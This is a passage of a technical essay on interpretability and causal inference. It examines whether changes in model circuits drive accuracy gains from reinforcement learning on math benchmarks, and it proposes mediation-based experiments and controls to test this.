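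They then restored the original weights in some layers of the trained model, or kept the new weights in only a few layers. The table shows percent accuracy on questions they classified as leaked, for the conditions with reported figures.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78 | 50 |
| After training with false rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 returned to original weights | 86 | 72 |
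| Layers 21–22 returned to original weights | 92 | 78 |
| New weights only in layers 18–20 | – | 42 |
| New weights only in layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
| New weights only in layers 18–22 | – | 46 |

Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 60% of the gain on MATH-500 and 42% on MinervaMath. But keeping the new weights only in layers 18 to 22 left the model less accurate on MinervaMath than it was before training. Much of the gain therefore depends on these layers, but at least on MinervaMath, changing them alone is not enough to produce any of it.

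The way Yan and colleagues classify questions is a weakness. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that the model solved no new questions through better reasoning. The starting model also answers 78% of the MATH-500 group correctly, so the group can't consist only of questions it reliably got wrong.

In another test, the researchers scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer up or down during generation. At layer 18, accuracy on the contaminated tests rose by 4.4% when they amplified the neurons and fell by 3.8% when they suppressed them. But they had chosen the neurons partly because they tended to promote the correct answer's tokens, so amplifying them might help even without memorization. Scaling had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, a test the model was unlikely to have seen. This makes memorization the more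 likely explanation, but the effect of scaling is small compared with the gain from training.

A more selective version suppresses neurons only when a probe detects signs of a leaked problem. It acted on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. It never acted on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy there could not change. The probe's inactivity on these benchmarks is informative, but the unchanged accuracy is not separate evidence that the neurons are irrelevant there.

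A circuit like this can raise test scores without improving reasoning. Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to a certain problem is 42, but its usual method gives 40. If training strengthens the path that recalls 42, the score rises, and removing the path lowers it again. Both transplanting and removing the path would confirm that it causes the gain. On a new problem with different numbers, however, there is no memorized answer to recall, so only problems that the model can't have memorized show whether the score reflects reasoning.

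This also affects how to interpret the steering results of Venhoff and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. Some of the accuracy that steering recovered could come from easier recall. Measuring edge scores after training with false rewards would also be useful. If intensity rose as much as it does with correct rewards, intensity would be a poor sign of better reasoning.

### New attention heads and rewards for internal diversity

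In a circuit analysis, Park and colleagues found that GRPO activated a few new attention heads. Another experiment could remove those heads from the trained model and measure how much of the gain disappears. Researchers would also have to remove equally active heads that were already in use before training, and compare the effects. Gupta and Gupta removed heads in a fairly similar experiment, but GRPO had hardly changed the behavior they measured.

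Even a clear result would only concern particular heads, while Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis is about the whole network. Training a model to increase its internal diversity would test the hypothesis more closely. Hu and colleagues describe a step in this direction by Huang and colleagues, who measure exploration from a model's hidden states (its internal states at each token) instead of its next-token probabilities. Hu and colleagues suggest that training could then encourage exploration and the use of known good answers at the same time.

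A simple version would add a bonus to the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} + \eta \times \text{hidden-state diversity}$$

Researchers could train one model with a positive $\eta$, one with a negative $\eta$ and one without the bonus, all at the same temperature. If accuracy rose and fell with internal diversity, the result would support the driver view more strongly than the temperature experiment does, because the researchers would be deliberately changing the proposed cause.

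But the bonus would also change which groups of answers the model learns from. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and their bonuses are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The model would learn nothing from this group without the bonuses, but with them the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as large as those from a real difference in correctness. Making $\eta$ ten times smaller would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\eta$. Groups in which every answer is wrong would also start to affect the model. A comparison run with the same bonuses shuffled at random among the answers would show how much these extra updates matter.

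The bonus could also work mainly by changing the text the model writes. GRPO would favor answers whose wording produces varied hidden states, perhaps because they are longer or switch between words and equations, even if the model still processed any given text the same way. Researchers could avoid this by adding a term to the training loss that acts directly on the hidden states for a fixed text, but this could still change accuracy in other ways. They would also have to check that the edge scores changed, since varied hidden states are not the same as varied edge scores.

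These interventions change particular directions, attention patterns, layers, neurons or parts of a weight update. Several show that specific internal changes affect behavior, but none sets overall activation intensity or diversity and then measures accuracy. A strong effect from one component is little evidence about whether a higher average over all edges helps.

Overall intensity can change without affecting the answers. Doubling all of a model's logits changes its edge scores, but a model that always writes the most probable token would still give the same answers. Higher average intensity therefore cannot improve accuracy by itself. If the driver view is right, the rise must come from particular changes in how the model processes a problem, and an experiment would need to reproduce or remove those changes.

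## What a convincing causal test would require

Mediation analysis estimates how much of the gain passes through the internal changes. It also determines which combinations of the starting and trained models researchers have to test.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's direct effect, researchers would give each patient the drug but hold aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, they would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken with it.

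In the present question, reinforcement learning takes the place of the drug and the circuit changes take the place of the aspirin. Let $Y(x, m)$ be accuracy, where $x$ is 1 if the rest of the model has gone through reinforcement learning and 0 if it hasn't, and $m$ is the state of the circuits, which is $M_0$ before training and $M_1$ after it. With $E$ for an average, the three effects are

$$\text{Total} = E[Y(1, M_1)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

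$$\text{Direct} = E[Y(1, M_0)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

$$\text{Indirect} = E[Y(0, M_1)] - E[Y(0, M_0)]$$

Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had anyway under one of the two conditions. To measure a controlled direct effect, researchers instead fix the mediator at one chosen value in both conditions. An indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant can block the route through the circuits but not the direct route.

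Suppose training raises accuracy from 40% to 55%, and researchers manage to build both hybrids. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Circuits as before training | Circuits as after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model as before training | 40% | 46% |
| Rest of the model as after training | 47% | 55% |

The total effect is 15 points, the indirect effect 6 and the direct effect 7. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 13 because 2 points of the gain appear only when both the circuits and the rest of the model have changed. Adding the circuit changes to the starting model therefore recovers 6 of the 15 points (40%), but removing them from the trained model lowers the score by 8 (53%). Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models but not in general, so anyone who claims that "half the gain" passes through the circuits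 has to specify whether the test added the circuit changes or removed them.

Adding the circuit changes and removing them can give opposite results. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug cures the patient. The equivalent accuracies in the table would be 40%, 40%, 40% and 55%. Adding the circuit changes would then produce none of the gain, while removing them would eliminate all of it.

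When researchers cannot build the hybrids, they can sometimes estimate the indirect effect from data with the mediation formula, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{Indirect} = \sum_m E[Y \mid x=0, m]\,\big(P(m \mid x=1) - P(m \mid x=0)\big)$$

This calculation weights the accuracy of untrained models at each level of the mediator by how much more common training makes that level. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives four assumptions behind the general formula. The first three amount to assuming that the treatment and the mediator are effectively random once researchers account for measured background variables. The fourth, cross-world independence, requires a patient's outcome at given doses of the drug and aspirin to be unrelated to how much aspirin that patient would have taken under the other treatment.

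Published models don't meet these assumptions, because nobody assigned their edge scores at random. A model with higher intensity may also have had better training data, for example.

Language models remove one obstacle that Pearl describes in medicine, where researchers would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment. A model can answer the same question twice under identical conditions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators between the input and the output. Their treatment was a change to the text. In a study of reinforcement learning, the treatment has to be the change in parameters, and the mediator has to be something that training altered.

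### Adding the change and removing it

Researchers can test sufficiency by adding the circuit change to the starting model, but if they do only this, they may overlook other ways to produce the same gain. If they only test necessity, by removing the change from the trained model, they may mistake general damage for the loss of a specific mechanism.

Circuit research has formulas for a similar pair of tests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two measures. With $s$ for a model's score on a task, $C$ for the circuit, $\bar{C}$ for everything outside it, $M$ for the whole model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, they are

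$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{s(\bar{C}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour.

Circuits often do better on faithfulness than on ablation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. The circuit reached at least 95% faithfulness in 14 cases, but ablating it cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model could still largely make the same prediction without it, which indicates that other pathways supported the same word.

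Comparing lists of important edges before and after training cannot replace these tests. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits can share most of their edges and still differ in faithfulness, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes.

### Controls that match the intervention

Random changes of equal size, as used in several of the transplant experiments, help show whether an effect depends on a particular piece of information or would follow from any disturbance.

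In *Copying Before Suppression*, for example, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, "John". In a model with 160 million parameters, they replaced the internal state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the logit of the correct name, relative to that of the repeated name, by 0.953. Replacing the state with a random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the improvement came from destroying the old state rather than from the imported name.

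A result can also pass the random control and still be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small Qwen3 model answering questions about capital cities and selected 12 of its neurons. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead, because their activity was nearly constant across questions. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular city.

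For reinforcement learning, an equivalent control would be to transplant the internal changes from a training run that did not improve accuracy, such as one with random rewards in a model that such rewards do not help. If this raises accuracy as much as transplanting the changes from a successful run, the effect has little to do with what the successful run learned.

Researchers should also repeat the measurements on unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a task's circuit should differ meaningfully from the circuits of other tasks, and finds that circuits made of whole components overlap substantially because they share most of their feed-forward blocks. Zhang and colleagues also treat whole blocks as components, so their scores might rise on almost any text after training. If the scores rose as much on unrelated text, such as recipes, the rise would be a poor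 explanation of the model's improvement in mathematics.

### A signal that researchers can read but the model may not use

An internal measure can predict success accurately without contributing to it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect from a model's internal state whether its written solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. Probing the state after the first step gave 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text of that step.

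The researchers then tried four ways of using this signal to raise accuracy and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal". In one, the probe chose the best of several finished solutions, and in another, the model revised the solutions that the probe flagged. Neither tests causation inside the model, because neither intervenes on its internal states. Steering is a better test. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the steering strength and the model.

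The fourth attempt was activation patching, which Yuan and colleagues consider their strongest evidence. They blended states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. With an equal blend, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. But the two solutions contain different words at each position, so the imported states did not fit the surrounding text and the output became incoherent. Such a patch would lower accuracy whether or not the error signal matters. Researchers can guard against this by checking that a patched model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before.

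Subtracting the error direction on the same set of problems disturbed the models much less. The 3B model stayed at 65% accuracy, which suggests that its accuracy does not depend on that direction. However, the 7B model rose from 33% to 47%, an exception the researchers do not discuss. Its accuracies are all consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, the model went from five correct answers to seven, which could easily be chance, so it remains unclear whether its accuracy depends on the error direction.

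Nagar and Tan found a simpler case when they gave their Tic-Tac-Toe models boards that cannot occur in a legal game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, but the models still chose ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards, so the information had no visible influence on their choice. Edge scores that closely follow accuracy during training could likewise measure something that doesn't influence the model's answers.

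### Backup components and interchangeable circuits

When researchers remove a circuit, backup components can hide its role. Yavuz cites McGrath and colleagues, who describe how later layers compensate for an ablated layer, which they call the Hydra effect. If removing a strengthened circuit would lower a model's score by 8 points but backups restored 5, researchers would measure a loss of only 3 points.

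Researchers could measure the missing 5 points using Pearl's path-specific effects. They would remove the circuit's output from its usual route to the answer, but give the backup components the states from an undisturbed run so that these components don't compensate. Such effects often can't be estimated from observational data, but researchers can compute every intermediate state in a neural network. The intervention does, however, put the model in a combination of states that never occurs naturally. Reporting the performance loss both with and without compensation would be more informative than reporting only one.

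Several circuits can also support the same behaviour before anyone intervenes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes this from compensation and reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

In a second study, Yavuz measured how many neurons in a selected group are needed to change a model's answer. The model is asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is identifying Simba. Copying in the activity of 12 neurons recorded on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" makes the model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

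Across similar questions, the full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened much more often when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

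Theory also gives us reason to expect many equally good circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. DeepSeek-Math's 1,891 edges, for example, have about $10^{569}$ subsets. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences in output do not change which answer the model gives.

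Suppose reinforcement learning strengthens two circuits, and either one is enough to produce the whole gain. If a researcher returns one circuit to its old strength, the gain remains, so the researcher might dismiss that circuit as a by-product. Another researcher might add either circuit to the starting model, recover the whole gain, and call that circuit the mechanism. Removing both circuits together would reveal their joint contribution. A successful transplant of one circuit shows at most that it is one sufficient route to the gain.

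### Seeds, advance decisions and newly solved problems

Repeating the training with different random seeds protects against mistaking one lucky run for an effect. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine further training runs with a different seed, data order or set of initial parameters, and the early preference for the repeated name appeared in all nine. More runs are needed when results vary more between seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, seven runs per condition will detect a true difference of 5 points about 80% of the time.

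Fixing the metrics, steps and thresholds in advance would avoid the problem with the choice of windows in the temperature experiment. Dahiya and Blondin selected attention heads on one set of prompts, then froze the selection and tested it on prompts with other names and sentence templates. Yavuz wrote down his definitions in advance and published a list of later changes. No subset reached his original threshold for a strong effect, for instance.

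The test must include problems that the model could not solve before training, since these account for the gain. If the model solves a problem half the time both before and after training, comparing one answer from each version will make the problem look newly solved in 25% of cases. The trained model will then fail it half the time on a second attempt, so an intervention with no effect would seem to remove half of the gain on such problems. Researchers can avoid this by classifying each problem from many sampled answers and testing the intervention on newly sampled answers.

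### Whether anyone can set an average

Researchers can meet any of these standards only if they can change the proposed cause. They can change a neuron or an attention pattern, but the driver hypothesis is about intensity and diversity, which summarize thousands of scores.

Intensity, information complexity and kurtosis do not depend on which of a model's edges have which scores, so very different models can have the same values. These metrics would be identical for a model whose highest scores are on edges that carry out arithmetic and one with the same scores on edges that handle punctuation. A real network probably could not reach most of the possible arrangements of scores, but the metrics do not separate the useful arrangements from the useless ones.

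Other summaries have the same limitation. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) use a number called CKA to measure how similarly a model processes a question under different instructions, and they point out that equal CKA values do not imply equal activations. Averaging over problems also hides differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the usual circuit discovery methods for averaging scores over all examples of a task without checking whether the model handles them in the same way.

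Total cholesterol is an ambiguous cause. It includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which does not, so the effect of raising total cholesterol by 10% depends on which of the two increases. Likewise, higher intensity may not have a single effect.

*Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (2019) offers a standard for intervening on mediators that nobody can set directly. An intervention is "organic" if it meets two conditions. First, it must give untreated cases the same distribution of mediator values that treatment would have produced. Second, cases that reach a given value because of the intervention must have the same outcomes as untreated cases that reach it without the intervention.

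The second condition is hard to meet here. If researchers doubled all of a starting model's logits to raise its intensity to the trained model's level, its most probable tokens would not change. The intervention would therefore be organic only if untrained models with naturally higher intensity were also no better at mathematics. If researchers raise intensity in three different ways and accuracy responds differently each time, at most one method can be organic, and a single estimate of the effect of intensity would be meaningless.

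A fairer manipulation would reproduce the pattern of changes that reinforcement learning makes, not just their average. Researchers could record the signed score of every edge on a fixed set of worked solutions before and after ordinary training, then train a model towards the later scores or hold it at the earlier ones. They would have to keep the model's average confidence the same to rule out shortcuts such as rescaling the logits. This would test whether these particular circuit changes drive the gain. Matching only the averages tests the broader, more ambiguous claim by Zhang and colleagues.

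### The experiment

The starting point would be a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Researchers would train it in four ways, with several seeds each:

- ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO
- the same training with a penalty that holds intensity and diversity at their starting levels
- the same training with an equally costly but irrelevant penalty
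- further SFT with a term that pushes the metrics up to the levels that ordinary reinforcement learning reaches

The last group needs a comparison group with the same SFT examples but no added term.

For the second group, the training loss would be

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_1 (I - I_0)^2 + \lambda_2 (H - H_0)^2 + \lambda_3 (K - K_0)^2$$

where $I$, $H$ and $K$ are the current intensity, information complexity and kurtosis, the subscript 0 marks their starting values, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty. Researchers would compute all three on fixed texts that neither model wrote, so that the model cannot satisfy the penalty by writing different answers. The starting values are known before training begins, so this group approximates $Y(1, M_0)$, the trained model with its old circuits, provided that the penalty does nothing else.

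The penalty would be difficult to implement because edge scores already contain a gradient, so training on them requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues computed only first derivatives and still ran out of memory on some longer texts with two 80-gigabyte processors. Information complexity also jumps whenever a score moves from one bin of the histogram to another, so training would need a smoothed version. A realistic first test would use short texts and a model with one or two billion parameters. Exact ablation on a sample of edges could confirm that the penalty controls the circuits and not just the errors of EAP.

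An irrelevant penalty has to restrict the model about as much as the real one. Researchers could hold the same three metrics at their starting levels on unrelated text, such as weather reports in another language, and adjust the penalty until both groups' predictions on general text differ equally from the starting model's. They could not match the groups on accuracy in mathematics, because that is the outcome being tested. They would also have to check that intensity on mathematical text still rises in the group with the irrelevant penalty, because that penalty may also hold down the metrics in mathematics if the model uses the same blocks for both kinds of text.

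All the reinforcement learning groups would use the same questions, reward and temperature, but as the models diverged they would write different answers and so learn from different samples. A stricter version would record the answers and advantages from the ordinary run and train the penalized models on those. This would hold the training signal fixed, but the penalized models would no longer learn from their own answers. If both versions gave the same result, different samples would not explain it.

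The three positions predict the following:

| Training | The changes drive the gain | The changes are by-products | Training changes which abilities the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Accuracy and metrics rise | Accuracy and metrics rise | Accuracy rises, but pass@256 does not |
| Reinforcement learning, metrics held | Clearly less accurate than with the irrelevant penalty | As accurate as with the irrelevant penalty | As accurate as with the irrelevant penalty, if the model can still change its choices at a few tokens |
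| Reinforcement learning, irrelevant penalty | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| SFT, metrics pushed up | More accurate than plain SFT | No more accurate than plain SFT | No more accurate than plain SFT, unless the push happens to improve the model's choices |

The invented model improves from 40% to 55% with ordinary training. It might reach 45% with the metrics held and 53% with the irrelevant penalty. Holding the metrics would then lower the final score by 10 points, 2 of which would come from having any such penalty. This would suggest that the circuit changes account for the other 8 of the 15 points gained, the same as the loss from removing them in the earlier table. If SFT with raised metrics also beat plain SFT by 6 points, the driver view would have good support from both holding the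 metrics and raising them.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

The by-product view and the third position make almost the same predictions about the penalties, because the third position explains where the gain comes from, and the rise in the metrics could still be a side effect. Only pass@k at large k and tests on problems that the starting model never solves would help to separate the two views, and neither depends on the penalties.

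If both penalized groups learned little, the penalties would have been too strong. Researchers would have to weaken them until the group with the irrelevant penalty improved, and then check whether the other penalty still kept the metrics from changing.

Equal accuracy in the two penalized groups would show that the gain does not require higher averages, but stronger circuits could still cause it. Suppose the gain depends on 20 of DeepSeek-Math's 1,891 edges, and their scores start at ten times the average. Training could double those scores and still satisfy the penalty on intensity by lowering all the others by about 12%, which would leave intensity unchanged.

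A large loss only in the group whose metrics were held fixed would favour the driver view without proving it. The easiest way for the model to keep its edge scores level may be to avoid the parameter changes that improve its answers. Similarly, the gardener from the earlier example could keep the paint on the pots from fading by moving the plants back into the shade, but the tomatoes would then ripen more slowly. Returning the scores to their old values after training, when the model has already learned, would be a useful check.

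The SFT group would be the hardest to interpret if it showed no benefit, because the added term might have raised the scores of edges that have nothing to do with mathematics. In that case, the driver hypothesis would not predict a gain. A better test would push each edge towards the score it has after reinforcement learning. If accuracy still did not improve, the driver hypothesis could be true only if the strengthened circuits need something else that reinforcement learning changes in order to work.
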